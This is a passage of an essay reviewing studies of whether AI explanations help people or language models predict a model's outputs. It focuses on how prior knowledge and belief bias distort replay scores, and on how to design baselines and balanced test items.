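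People predicted the AI's answers less accurately with 70% or 55% overlap than with full overlap, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlights, only some participants did much better than chance. Some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using. Higher ratings of the explanations correlated with better predictions only when the highlights were fully correct. This makes ratings less useful, because users of a real system usually don't know how accurate its explanations are.

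More recently, Hong and Roth applied the before-and-after comparison from *Evaluating Explainable AI* to language models' explanations of their own answers, with both people and language models as subjects. In a later paper, they compared such explanations with feature attributions put into words. Studies with people are hard to scale, as Poché and colleagues point out, so many recent tests use only language models.

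Researchers still run small studies with people, including a pilot in *Keeping Parts Honest*. Its 33 participants saw a photograph of a bird and four explanations, each giving the same model's evidence for a different species. With the species names hidden, participants picked the explanation they thought was for the true species. The replay score was how often their choice matched the model's prediction.

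The new model, whose explanations use separate parts of the bird, scored 51.5%. Two other part-based models scored 46.5% and 33.3%, and Grad-CAM scored 38.4%. Random guessing would score 25%. Each method had 99 trials, so the new model led the next-best method by five answers. The study reports no significance test for this score, and its one significant result (*p* = .02) concerns how often people picked the true species.

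It's also debatable whether this was a replay test, because nobody asked the participants to predict the model's output. Someone who recognised the bird and suspected the model was wrong would have lost a point by following the instructions. On the 50 trials where the new model was wrong, the published percentages imply that participants chose its answer 23 times and the true species 15 times. They may have chosen the model's answer because the explanation for that species looked the most convincing. The study had no condition without explanations, so it can't show how much any of them helped.

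## Do experiments show that prior knowledge changes replay results?

Experiments show that people's existing beliefs can raise or lower their replay scores considerably. In the clearest case, people predicted a model's correct outputs better on a familiar topic than on an unfamiliar one, and its incorrect outputs worse. There is much less evidence about whether prior knowledge changes the explanation gain. Most relevant studies either had no group without explanations or didn't ask people to predict a model's output.

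### Belief bias

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether one believes it instead of by whether it is logical. González and colleagues illustrate it with a pair of arguments from psychology:

- All birds are animals, and no animals can fly, so no birds can fly.
- All cats are animals, and no animals can fly, so no cats can fly.

Both arguments are valid because their conclusions follow from their premises, even though some animals can fly. But people call the argument about birds invalid more often than the one about cats, because they know that birds fly.

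Replay also asks people to set aside what they believe, and a subject with belief bias will tend to give the answer they think is true. According to psychological research that González and colleagues review, time pressure strengthens belief bias. This matters for replay because crowdworkers earn more per hour if they hurry.

The comparison with logic puzzles isn't exact, though, because the true answer to a question is good evidence of what an accurate model will output, whereas whether birds can fly has no bearing on whether an argument is valid. A subject who knows little about the model may reasonably guess the true answer. This becomes a bias when they keep doing it after seeing that the model usually answers differently.

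### An accurate model and an odd one

González and colleagues tested people on a model that usually answers differently from a person. In their reading comprehension task, a model receives a question and a short Wikipedia passage and answers with a span of words from the passage. They trained one version of BERT to answer questions properly, and it was right on about 75% of the questions in the study. They trained another to answer with the first occurrence in the passage of the question's last word, and it was right on about 15%.

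One question was when the Latin version of the word "Norman" was first recorded, which the passage dates to the 9th century. The question ends in "recorded", so the odd model searches the passage for that word and outputs it as the answer.

Each of the 123 crowdworkers answered 35 questions by marking the span they thought the model would choose, and saw the model's actual answer before moving on to the next question. Some saw no explanation. Others saw highlights on the ten words with the highest attribution scores for the start of the model's answer and the ten with the highest scores for its end, though the two sets often overlapped.

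The scores came from one of two methods. Plain gradients measure how much the model's output would change if the numbers representing a word changed slightly. Integrated gradients add up this sensitivity along a path from a neutral reference input *x*′, such as a blank text, to the real input *x*:

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*f*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] d*α*.

Here *f* is the model's output, and *α* runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the real input. Researchers introduced this method because plain gradients can give an important feature a low score, so one might expect it to explain the model better.

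González and colleagues treated each person's first 15 questions as practice and based their conclusions on the remaining 20, but their appendix also gives the results for all 35. The table shows how often people's predictions matched the model's output.

| Explanation | Accurate model, last 20 | Odd model, last 20 | Accurate model, all 35 | Odd model, all 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
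| Plain gradients | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.34 |

On the last 20 questions, integrated gradients did best for the accurate model and plain gradients did best for the odd one. González and colleagues conclude that a researcher who tested only an accurate model, as most do, could recommend the wrong method. In their view, subjects can rely on their beliefs when predicting the accurate model, while testing the odd one shows which explanation helps when those beliefs are no use.

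The results without explanations are consistent with belief bias. The odd model's rule is very simple, and subjects saw its answer after every question, but they matched it only 16% of the time and gave the true answer 48% of the time. With highlights, subjects gave the true answer only 6% of the time for plain gradients and 22% for integrated gradients, so most of them had stopped trying to answer the question correctly.

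### Does belief explain the reversal?

Subtracting the baseline can't remove the reversal, because both methods share the same baseline for each model. For the accurate model, the explanation gain was 0.34 with plain gradients and 0.39 with integrated gradients. For the odd model, it was 0.53 and 0.42. So if belief causes the reversal, it must affect how much each kind of explanation helps people, not only how well they predict without one.

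However, the reversal disappears when we include all 35 questions. Plain gradients are then ahead for both models, by 0.11 for the accurate one and 0.30 for the odd one. Leaving out practice questions is reasonable, but González and colleagues chose to drop 15 after seeing that accuracy rose at about that point. A different choice might have led them to recommend plain gradients throughout.

We can estimate what happened during practice by comparing the two sets of results. With plain gradients, subjects matched the odd model on more than half of the first 15 questions. With integrated gradients, they matched it on almost none of the first 15, then on 58% of the last 20. These figures are approximate because the published scores are averages over questions. People seem to have understood the plain gradient highlights almost immediately but needed practice with the integrated gradients ones.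 González and colleagues also note that integrated gradients seemed to need more training. The two methods may therefore differ mainly in how long people take to learn to read them, which may have nothing to do with belief.

The groups were also small. The researchers tested both models on a second set of passages too, which brought the number of conditions to twelve, and each person took part in only one. With about ten people per condition, one person's answers could move a score by as much as 0.10, twice the lead that integrated gradients had for the accurate model. The difference of 0.11 for the odd model was statistically significant, but the test compared average scores on the questions and didn't allow for differences between the people answering them. Prior knowledge was probably spread evenly across groups in the much larger apartment-price experiments, but we can't assume that for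 groups of ten.

Even a reliable reversal would be hard to attribute to people's beliefs, because the two models also differ in other ways. The odd model follows one rule and always answers with a single word, while the accurate model uses the meaning of the passage and can answer with several words. Either difference could make one attribution method work better than the other. To isolate the effect of belief, researchers would need two equally simple models, one that gives answers people would expect and one that doesn't.

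Highlights can also leak the model's answer, because the answer is part of the passage and may itself be highlighted. González and colleagues recognise this and argue that limiting the number of highlighted words controls it. But most answers in such a task are only a few words long, so ten highlighted words can easily include them. Someone who noticed that the odd model's answer was usually among the highlights could do well without working out the rule. We would expect the high scores seen so early in practice with plain gradients if the highlights gave the answer away.

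The subjects' beliefs were also less accurate than the argument requires. Without explanations, subjects working with the accurate model gave the true answer only 46% of the time, although it was in a short passage in front of them. With highlights from the same model, they gave it 81% or 88% of the time. The highlights helped people find the right answer, or perhaps saved them from reading the passage. People who don't know the right answer can't use it to predict the model, so the baseline of 0.45 probably reflects careless reading as well as belief.

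### The same model with misleading sentences

In my view the second set of passages would be a better test of belief if the groups were larger,

 because the model stays the same and only the passages change. González and colleagues added distractor sentences, which look relevant to the question and mislead models but not people. The accurate model's score for overlap with the true answers fell from 0.79 to 0.66.

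Subjects matched the model's answer 38% of the time without explanations, 49% with plain gradients and 52% with integrated gradients. These gains of 11 and 14 percentage points were about a third of the gains on the ordinary passages. With plain gradients, subjects gave the true answer more often (60%) than the model's answer. González and colleagues take this as a sign that subjects were relying on their own beliefs.

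This supports the idea that explanations help less when the model departs from what people expect, but the odd model departed much further and produced the largest gains in the study. People may find it easier to abandon their beliefs when the model is consistently strange than when it is usually sensible and sometimes wrong. The distractors may also have made the highlights less clear. The order of the two methods didn't reverse here, although only the distractor test kept the model the same.

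### Choosing between two models

In a second experiment, González and colleagues showed 48 crowdworkers the highlights from two models side by side and asked which model would perform better in practice. This kind of task, which the LIME paper also used, isn't replay.

People choosing between the accurate model and the odd one were correct 89% of the time with plain gradients and 95% with integrated gradients, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers then replaced the odd model with a smaller version of BERT that answered questions properly but scored about 20 points lower than the accurate model. People still chose correctly 85% of the time with plain gradients, but only 52% with integrated gradients, about the same as guessing.

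González and colleagues argue that people could use their beliefs to reject the odd model, whose highlights made no sense as an answer to the question, but not to separate two models that both behaved more or less as expected. That is plausible for integrated gradients, but it doesn't explain why people shown plain gradients did almost as well on the harder choice. Participants' comments suggest a simpler reason. About half of the people shown integrated gradients complained of irrelevant highlights, compared with about 15% of those shown plain gradients.

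The experiment varied the models and the highlights, but didn't measure what participants already knew. It shows that an explanation can pass an easy test and fail a harder one.

### Alcohol and chemicals

Psychologists at Trinity College Dublin varied how much people knew about the task while keeping the model's numbers and logic the same. They invented an app that decides whether a person is over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on weight, units of alcohol, duration of drinking, gender and whether the stomach is full or empty. They then renamed the features to create an app that decides whether a chemical is safe to handle. For example, units of alcohol became pH, and duration of drinking became duration of exposure. Most people have beliefs about alcohol, but very few have any about the chemical ratings.

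In the first experiment, 177 people saw one of the apps. They studied 16 cases, each with the app's decision and a one-sentence explanation. Half read causal explanations (e.g. Zoe was under the limit because she drank few units), and the others read counterfactual ones (e.g. she would have been over the limit if she had drunk more). Everyone then predicted the app's decision on 16 new cases, without explanations.

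The alcohol app made correct decisions, using a standard formula for blood alcohol. In a later experiment with 184 new people, the psychologists reversed every decision and explanation, so that someone might be under the limit because they drank on an empty stomach. The table shows how often people correctly predicted the app's decision, where guessing would score 50%.

| App | Alcohol | Chemicals |
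|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 66% | 56% |
| Reversed decisions | 42% | 52% |

Familiarity raised the score by 10 percentage points when the app was right and lowered it by 10 when the app was wrong (*p* < .001 for both). We would expect this pattern from the earlier worked example.

The reversed app also rules out the explanation that people did better with alcohol only because cases about drinking were easier to remember than cases about air-pollution ratings. Better memory should have helped with the reversed app too, but people did worse with it. After seeing 16 decisions that contradicted common sense, they still expected the next 16 to follow it. They were also more confident about alcohol than about chemicals, even when their predictions were worse than chance. These results are stronger evidence of belief bias than the reading-comprehension results, because the model's logic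 was the same for both topics.

However, the size of the effect depends on the cases. The psychologists chose people whose blood alcohol was close to the limit, where common sense helps little. Familiarity might have made a bigger difference, in both directions, with more obvious cases. The psychologists also acknowledge that an app that is wrong every time is very unusual.

These results only partly support Akhavan Rahnama's claim that people who understand the data poorly will predict the model's output poorly. Weak knowledge lowered people's scores when the model was right and raised them when it was wrong. Averaged over the two experiments, people scored 54% on each topic.

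### Did familiarity change what people learned?

Neither experiment had a group without explanations, so we can't calculate an explanation gain. Both compared causal with counterfactual explanations instead, because earlier work had found a trend in favour of both kinds over plain descriptions. Regardless of familiarity, people rated the counterfactual explanations as more helpful when the app was right, but predicted its decisions equally well with either kind.

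We can still estimate how much people learned from the 16 practice cases, because the original and reversed apps gave opposite decisions on the same test cases. On alcohol, people's answers agreed with the correct formula 66% of the time after seeing the original app and 58% after seeing the reversed one. On chemicals, the figures were 56% and 48%. So what people saw during practice moved their answers by 8 percentage points on both topics.

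This suggests that familiarity changed people's baseline but not how much they learned. The comparison is rough. It is between separate experiments, its margin of error is about 5 points either way, and participants in the later experiment were older on average (39 against 25). It also combines the effect of the explanations with the effect of seeing the app's decisions. Still, it is the best evidence from these experiments on whether familiarity changes the baseline or the gain.

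The psychologists ran two further experiments in which people made their own decisions, such as whether they would drive, instead of predicting the app's. Familiarity again increased agreement with the app when the app was right (63% against 57%) and reduced agreement when the app was wrong (43% against 53%). People behaved similarly in both tasks, as Yang and colleagues' theory would predict.

### Digits that people can't read

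Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, showed 96 English speakers how a neural network had labelled images of handwritten digits. Half of the images were familiar Arabic numerals, and half were unfamiliar digits in Kannada, a script from southern India. Each image came with the label and, as an explanation, three similar images from the network's training data. Participants rated how far they agreed that the label was correct, from 1 to 5.

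People recognised nearly all of the correct labels for familiar digits and 90% of those for Kannada digits. The difference was much larger for the network's mistakes, of which people identified 77% on familiar digits but only 43% on Kannada digits.

This is good evidence that people need to know a domain to notice a model's errors in it. The participants had seen a standard version of each Kannada digit beforehand, but didn't know how much a digit can vary before it becomes a different one. The three similar images evidently didn't make up for this lack of knowledge.

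The participants could see the network's output and only had to judge whether it was right, so their results don't show that unfamiliar digits would lower a replay score. In replay, someone who can read a badly written 3 would probably predict "3" and fail the trial if the network had classified it as a 5.

Everyone in the experiment saw explanations, so it also can't show whether the explanations helped more with one script than the other. Ford and Keane conclude that the explanations didn't help people identify mistakes in Kannada digits. People did badly with the explanations, but they might have done even worse without them.

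In both scripts, participants rated the explanations as more helpful for correct labels than for mistakes. Ford and Keane suggest that people may find an explanation helpful when the label is easy to confirm, whatever the explanation contributes. Similarly, in the alcohol experiments, people rated explanations as more helpful for alcohol than for chemicals when the app was right, but less helpful when it was wrong. These ratings seem to depend partly on whether people agree with the model.

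### Reoffending and forests

Wang and Yin included a group without explanations, so their study is more useful for measuring the gain from explanations. One task was to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and the other was to predict whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending.

The main experiments had 782 participants for reoffending and 561 for forests. For each of 32 cases, participants made a prediction, saw the model's prediction with or without an explanation, and made a final prediction. The four types of explanation showed how important each feature was to the model, how much each feature contributed to that prediction, similar cases, and changes that would have altered the prediction.

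Wang and Yin judged each explanation by whether it improved people's understanding of the model, helped them recognise when the model was uncertain, and led them to trust it when they should. When the model made predictions about forests, a topic people knew little about, many of the explanations achieved none of these aims. When it predicted reoffending, a more familiar topic, feature contributions achieved more of these aims than the other explanations did. *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* reports a larger set of three experiments that also varied the model's complexity. Feature contributions still did well on the more familiar topic when the model was complex.

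These results suggest that prior knowledge can affect how much an explanation helps people predict the model's output, as well as how well they predict it without one. A list of contributions may be more useful to someone who has some idea why a defendant's age or previous offences would matter. If so, people who know little about a topic would benefit less from the same explanation, as Akhavan Rahnama suspected.

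But this was not a replay test either. Participants saw the model's prediction on every case, and the researchers measured understanding with questions at the end. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* is right to count these as a test of objective understanding,

 since the questions had right and wrong answers. That 2022 survey of user studies credits counterfactual explanations and feature importance with improving it. But answering questions about how a model works isn't the same as predicting its output on particular cases.

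A model of reoffending might also be easier to explain than a model of forests, even to someone who knew nothing about either. The alcohol experiments avoided this problem by keeping the numbers the same. The 83% figure is self-reported, and many people have opinions about crime without knowing much about who reoffends. If the participants were overconfident, the study may have compared strong beliefs with weak ones rather than good knowledge with poor knowledge.

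### Experts, novices and recent studies

Another approach is to give the same task to people who know different amounts about it. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, from MIT's Institute for Medical Engineering and Science, describes a study in which primary care providers and people without medical training diagnosed skin diseases, with and without AI systems that explained their predictions. The non-experts became more accurate, but largely because they deferred to the AI. They trusted explanations written by a language model whether they were right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing. Incorrect advice didn't mislead the clinicians in the same way.

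This shows that experts and novices can use the same explanation differently. The study measured whether people diagnosed the disease correctly, so we can't tell from it which group would predict the AI's output better.

Recent studies that do ask people to predict a model's output provide less evidence about expertise. In a preliminary study for *Transferable XAI*, 16 students with backgrounds such as economics and robotics learned how one AI made its predictions and then tried to understand another in a different domain. The researchers report that this was difficult for students without knowledge of the new domain. This fits Akhavan Rahnama's claim, but the finding is based on what the students did and said, not on a comparison of replay scores between people who knew the domain and people who didn't.

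Baer and colleagues instead chose a task in which neither domain knowledge nor visual intuition would help. They argue that anyone who predicts the AI's decisions better than chance in such a task must have learned something about the AI's rule. This design makes a good score easier to interpret, but it can't show how the same highlights would have worked for people who already had beliefs about the answer. The alcohol experiments suggest that such people would have done better or worse depending on whether the AI agreed with them.

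## Does using language models as subjects remove the problem?

Using language models as subjects doesn't remove the problem of prior knowledge, because a language model also has a lot of information about the task before it is given any explanation. In some tests, it can predict a classifier's output fairly well from the category names alone. But researchers can measure this prior knowledge more easily in a language model than in a person, because they can run the same model thousands of times with and without each piece of information.

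### Training a subject from scratch

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so most test only a few kinds of explanation. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* that researchers often choose which ones to test by popularity, with little reason to think they will help. They propose SimEvals, a method in which researchers first screen explanations with a machine-learning model, called an agent, and then test only the promising ones on people.

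For a replay test, the researcher collects many inputs, along with the classifier's output and an explanation for each, and trains an agent to predict the output from the input and the explanation. If each input has ten features and the explanation gives every feature a score, the agent receives twenty numbers. The researcher then measures the agent's accuracy on new inputs and trains another agent for the next kind of explanation. Chen and colleagues found that when agents did significantly better with one explanation than another, people did too.

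Like the alien in the earlier example, an agent of this kind starts without knowing what any feature means. Its accuracy shows how much useful information an explanation contains, but not whether people could use it. Chen and colleagues deliberately left human biases out. The agent also sees an explanation of the same input whose output it must predict, so leakage can raise its accuracy.

### Questions without right answers

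A language model doesn't need this training, since it can read the same instructions and explanations as a person. However, it may already be able to answer the questions correctly. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid this in *ALMANACS* by using questions with no objectively right answer. They give the example of a model that usually answers calculus questions correctly. A text that teaches calculus would help a subject predict the model's answers, even if it contained nothing about the model.

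The questions covered topics such as moral dilemmas, hiring decisions and harmful requests. The subject, GPT-4, had to predict the probability that a smaller language model would answer "yes". GPT-4 first saw ten similar questions with the smaller model's answers, either with or without explanations. It never saw an explanation for the question it was being tested on.

The main measure of error was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the questions:

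*y* log(*y* / *ỹ*) + (1 − *y*) log((1 − *y*) / (1 − *ỹ*)),

where *y* is the smaller model's probability of answering "yes" and *ỹ* is GPT-4's prediction of it. A perfect prediction gives 0. If the true probability is 0.8 and GPT-4 predicts 0.6, the error is about 0.09, using natural logarithms.

Mills and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation on two models. Without explanations, GPT-4's average error was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other. With explanations, it was between 0.09 and 0.10 for the first and between 0.08 and 0.10 for the second. None of the four kinds reliably reduced the error.

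This wasn't because GPT-4 can't use explanations. In another test, the researchers replaced the smaller model with a simple artificial formula and wrote explanations of it themselves. GPT-4's error fell from 0.54 to 0.30 with a rough description of the formula, and to 0.16 with its exact weights.

GPT-4 may have needed explanations of the real models less because it could already partly predict how language models answer such questions. Without explanations, it predicted the artificial formula worse than a simple statistical baseline did, but predicted the real models slightly better than the same baseline. If this is the reason, choosing questions without right answers removes only part of the effect of the subject's prior knowledge.

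Ten people also tried a sample of the questions. Overall, the explanations didn't clearly help them either, and on almost every topic they predicted the models' answers less accurately than GPT-4 did.

### Thousands of tests for seven dollars

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used language models to compare concept-based explanations, which describe a model using ideas broader than single words. Researchers find these concepts by looking for patterns in the model's internal activity and describe each one, for example, by the words that activate it most strongly.

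First, the subject reads a description of the task, which may include the concepts that matter most for each class. It then sees examples of the classifier's outputs, which may come with explanations. Finally, it predicts the classifier's outputs for new inputs without explanations, to prevent leakage. Researchers run the same test with no explanations at all to get a baseline.

*ConSim* ran 24,560 versions of this test with the language model GPT-4o-mini for about $7. Nguyen's 8,100 human judgements on film reviews cost $243, at three cents each. *ConSim* still recommends language models only as an approximation that can help researchers decide which human studies are worth running.

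### Good predictions from class names alone

In a follow-up, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché and colleagues examined how much the explanations contributed. They used six datasets, covering film reviews, news topics, occupations and emotions, and four language models as subjects (Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B). Besides concepts, they tested feature attributions and reasons written by a language model.

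In the simplest baseline, the subject saw a task description and the class names, but no explanations or examples of the classifier's output. It still scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

Knowing the right answers isn't enough to get this score, because the researchers chose the inputs so that the classifier was right on half of them. If *r* is the share of the classifier's correct outputs that the subject matches, and *e* is the share of its mistakes that the subject matches, then

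score = ½*r* + ½*e*.

Since *r* can't be more than 1, a score of 0.7 means *e* is at least 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4. The subject must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without seeing any of them. If it matched only 90% of the correct outputs, it must have matched 50% of the mistakes.

So the subject and the classifier often made the same mistakes. Some of the texts may be misleading or mislabeled. Unlike the students in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, the language models had no examples to learn from, so their scores must have come from prior knowledge.

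The same baseline gave a very different result on one set of film reviews. The subjects classified the reviews themselves instead of predicting the classifier's output. They labeled more than 90% of the reviews correctly, so they matched the classifier on only about half. Prior knowledge can therefore produce a score of 0.5 or 0.7 on balanced items, depending on how many of the classifier's mistakes the subject would also make.

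### Small gains from explanations

For Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4, concept-based explanations generally raised the score by only one to three percentage points. Feature attributions significantly helped only Qwen, and written reasons didn't reliably help any of the three. Every kind of explanation lowered Llama's score. Poché and colleagues suggest that this may be because Llama was the least capable of the four models.

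Very different explanations could lead to the same score. In one test, the subject had to predict whether a classifier would label a biography as a dentist's, a physician's or a surgeon's. One method gave the concept "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth, board-certified" as a sign of a dentist. Another gave only "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as a sign that someone was not a dentist. The average score was 0.712 with both methods. The subject may have already known that dentists work on teeth, which would help explain the equal scores.

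The researchers' shortcut hypothesis is that the subjects' predictions come mainly from their knowledge of the task, and that explanations change them only slightly. In support, they found that any two versions of the prompt led to the same prediction on 77% to 90% of items, on average. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the subjects ignored the explanations. A subject could use an explanation that supports the answer it would have given anyway.

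Explanations helped most clearly on a dataset of emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. The subjects' scores without explanations were lower on this dataset, which left more room for improvement. The result fits the shortcut hypothesis, since subjects who can't easily solve the task themselves have more reason to use what they learn about the classifier.

Poché and colleagues also tried telling the subject to reproduce the classifier's output, "even when you would otherwise disagree". This generally lowered the scores. The instruction may have led subjects to expect mistakes without helping them predict which ones. People also tend to answer from their own beliefs when asked to predict a model, as the alcohol experiments showed, so clear instructions are unlikely to solve the problem for people or language models.

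### Hiding the class names

Subjects can do well from the class names alone, so *ConSim* also includes tests that replace the names with labels such as "Class 0" and "Class 1". A subject then has to work out what each label means, and without examples or explanations it can only guess.

Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another problem. They added a baseline explanation that only names each class, for example by telling the subject that Class 0 is associated with the concept "surgeon". The name gives no information about how the classifier recognises surgeons, but the baseline beat every real concept-based method. On average, it scored 0.138 higher than no explanation and 0.022 higher than the best real method.

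When the class names were visible, the same baseline improved the score by only 0.002 over no explanation. Its advantage with hidden names therefore came from revealing what the labels meant. Once Class 0 is identified as "surgeon", the subject can go back to classifying the biographies itself.

Real explanations probably benefit in the same way. "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" identifies the hidden class almost as clearly as the word "dentist" does. The figures above imply that the best real method beat no explanation by about 0.116 when the class names were hidden, but by at most about 0.02 when they were visible. Much of the difference could come from decoding the labels. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't fix this, because synonyms and related words would still reveal the classes.

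These results come from language models with up to 15 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning first. Larger models, or models that reason before answering, might make better use of explanations. The language models had also probably encountered the datasets in training, or could handle them without help, so explanations might matter more on unfamiliar tasks.

### Human or machine common sense

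*Do Models Explain Themselves?* requires subjects to fill the gaps in an explanation with human common sense, even when the subject is a language model instead of a person.

But a language model's common sense may be closer to the tested model's than to a person's. If both models wrongly treat pigs as non-omnivores, as in the earlier example, the language model may correctly predict the tested model's answer where a person wouldn't. Its higher score would come from the shared mistake and wouldn't measure the quality of the explanation.

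The paper tested how well language models could replace people as subjects. Each subject saw a model's answer to one question and its explanation, and judged what answer, if any, they implied for a related question. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-4's agreement with people was 0.49 and people's agreement with each other was 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In a second task, about which of two replies a model would prefer, the figures were 0.30 and 0.27. GPT-4 therefore agreed with people about as much as they agreed with each other, but people often disagreed.

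The researchers then used people as subjects for the general-knowledge questions and GPT-4 for the preference task. GPT-4 was also one of the two models they were testing, so it was sometimes predicting its own outputs. This doesn't seem to have helped it much. GPT-4's outputs were 6.5 percentage points easier to predict than those of the older GPT-3.5 in the preference task, compared with 5.5 points in the general-knowledge task, where people made the predictions.

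Overall, the predictions were right about 80% of the time on general knowledge and 89% on preferences. The researchers suspect that the models made simpler decisions in the preference task, but the change of topic could also explain the difference. They didn't measure how well subjects would have predicted without explanations, so these figures don't show how much the explanations helped.

### Models that explain themselves

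Hong and Roth measured this baseline in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, using questions from the same general-knowledge dataset. They showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. The volunteers predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one.

The explanations raised people's replay score from 61.4% to 63.4%. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The two language models' gains seemed far larger, at about 30 percentage points for the weaker model and 15 for the stronger one.

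The language models could decline to guess, which Hong and Roth counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose. In one condition, the weaker language model answered 44% of the questions without explanations and 77% with them. Its score rose from 0.358 to 0.659, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 0.808 to 0.854. If it had guessed at random instead of declining, its score would have risen by about 0.14 (from about 0.64 to 0.77) instead of 0.30.

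Most of the apparent benefit therefore came from the language model being more willing to answer. Its gain of 0.14 is still much larger than people's gain of 0.02, although people saw only a small sample of the questions. The weaker language model's predictions matched people's about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The paper's detailed results imply about 57% for the stronger model, so a more capable language model isn't necessarily a better substitute for a person.

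### Borrowed explanations

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth used only language models as subjects. GPT-5-mini predicted how three smaller language models would answer 1,204 follow-up questions about Wikipedia passages. The table shows how much each kind of explanation increased the share of predictions that exactly matched the smaller model's answer.

| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in percentage points |
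|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18 to 24 |
| The sentence that most influenced the answer | 10 to 17 |
| A reason written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| The word that most influenced the answer | −1 to 1 |

Hong and Roth also gave the subject reasoning from a model other than the one being predicted. Reasoning by one of the models, Llama, improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by 18 points on average, so about three quarters of the benefit remained when the reasoning came from a different model. Hong and Roth conclude that the reasoning mainly provides information about the task, and some about the particular model.

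In one example, the follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without the reasoning, GPT-5-mini predicted that the smaller model would answer 1890. When given the reasoning, which included the fact that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly predicted that the smaller model would call the question unanswerable. The reasoning had supplied a fact about the passage, which would help GPT-5-mini predict any model that had read the passage carefully.

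The paper describes the subject as seeing the passage, but the published prompts don't include it. If GPT-5-mini had to work without the passage, an explanation could have helped by quoting the passage, even if it revealed nothing about the smaller model. A sentence chosen at random improved predictions of Llama by 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the sentence that most influenced its answer. So the choice of sentence mattered, but some of the gain came from seeing more text.

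The results also depended on which model was the subject. With DeepSeek-R1 as the subject, Llama's reasoning still produced a gain of 18 points, but the most influential sentence produced a gain of only 4.

### What is easier to measure in a machine

It's hard to test the same person with and without an explanation, because they may remember the first attempt. A language model can start each test afresh, so researchers can use the same model in every condition without practice affecting the results. This also removes the risk that one group happens to know more than another, which was present with González and colleagues' small groups.

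Researchers can also change one piece of information at a time to see what the subject relies on. They can remove the examples, hide the class names or use another model's explanation, as in the experiments above. Testing people this way would usually require a new group for each change.

But a more precise baseline doesn't solve the blame problem, which applies to language models as well as people. Researchers can't make either forget what words mean. A language model may also have learned from much of the same text as the model it is predicting, which could lead both to make the same mistakes.

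A gain measured with a language model is therefore weak evidence of how much an explanation would help people, who have different prior knowledge. Automated tests may be most useful for deciding which explanations to test on people, as Chen and colleagues proposed. But they could still rule out explanations that people would find useful. When Mills and colleagues tested predictions about hiring decisions, the models' own reasoning helped people but made no difference to GPT-4's predictions.

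## Which study designs separate the explanation from prior knowledge?

A convincing study has to combine several controls to separate the explanation's effect from that of prior knowledge, because each control rules out only some of the possible reasons for a good or bad replay score.

### Baselines and balanced items

A no-explanation baseline shows whether subjects would have done just as well from what they already knew. Researchers can measure it in a separate group or in the same people. Using the same people avoids differences between groups, but improvement from practice can then be mistaken for a benefit of the explanation. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, everyone first made predictions without explanations, and González and colleagues object to this fixed order.

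A control group can take both rounds without explanations, to measure how much people improve anyway. If this group improves by 4 percentage points and the group with explanations improves by 10, only 6 points are due to the explanations. Randomising the order of the rounds instead wouldn't solve the problem, because people who saw the explanations first couldn't forget them before the baseline test.

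Luck can also distort a before-and-after comparison, since people who were unlucky in the first round tend to do better in the second. *Evaluating Explainable AI* checked for this and found that its largest gains came from groups whose baselines were above average or, in one case, about one point below, so bad luck in the first round probably didn't produce them.

Balancing the items makes the baseline easier to interpret. Suppose that the model is right on half of the items and there are two possible labels. Let *k*ᵣ be the share of items a subject labels correctly when the model is right, and *k*ᵥ the share when the model is wrong. If both are wrong about an item, they must have given it the same label. A subject who answers only from belief therefore matches the model at a rate of

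½*k*ᵣ + ½(1 − *k*ᵥ) = ½ + ½(*k*ᵣ − *k*ᵥ).

If the subject is equally good at both kinds of item, the last term is zero and the match rate is 0.5, for experts and novices alike. (With more labels, the rate is usually lower, because two wrong answers can differ.)

This result fails if some reviews mislead both people and the classifier, because *k*ᵣ will then be higher than *k*ᵥ. A subject who is right about 90% of the reviews that the classifier gets right, but only 60% of those it gets wrong, will match it 65% of the time without knowing anything about it. Subjects in the forward test in *Evaluating Explainable AI* would have needed to be 39 points more accurate on the items the classifier got right than on those it got wrong for belief alone to produce the 69.7% baseline. That gap seems large, so they had probably also learned something from the examples they studied.

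Researchers could reduce the problem by balancing the items against people's answers instead of the correct answers. They would ask a pilot group to label the items, then choose a set in which the group's most common answer matches the model's output for half the items. This wouldn't work for subjects whose beliefs are very different from the pilot group's.

Balancing also makes the model look worse than it is. The sentiment classifier in *Evaluating Explainable AI* was wrong on about 19% of reviews overall but on half of the reviews in the test. Reporting the scores on correct and incorrect outputs separately therefore helps. If subjects predict 85% of the correct outputs and 45% of the incorrect ones, their balanced score is 65%, but in ordinary use they would predict the classifier's output about 77% of the time (0.81 × 0.85 + 0.19 × 0.45).

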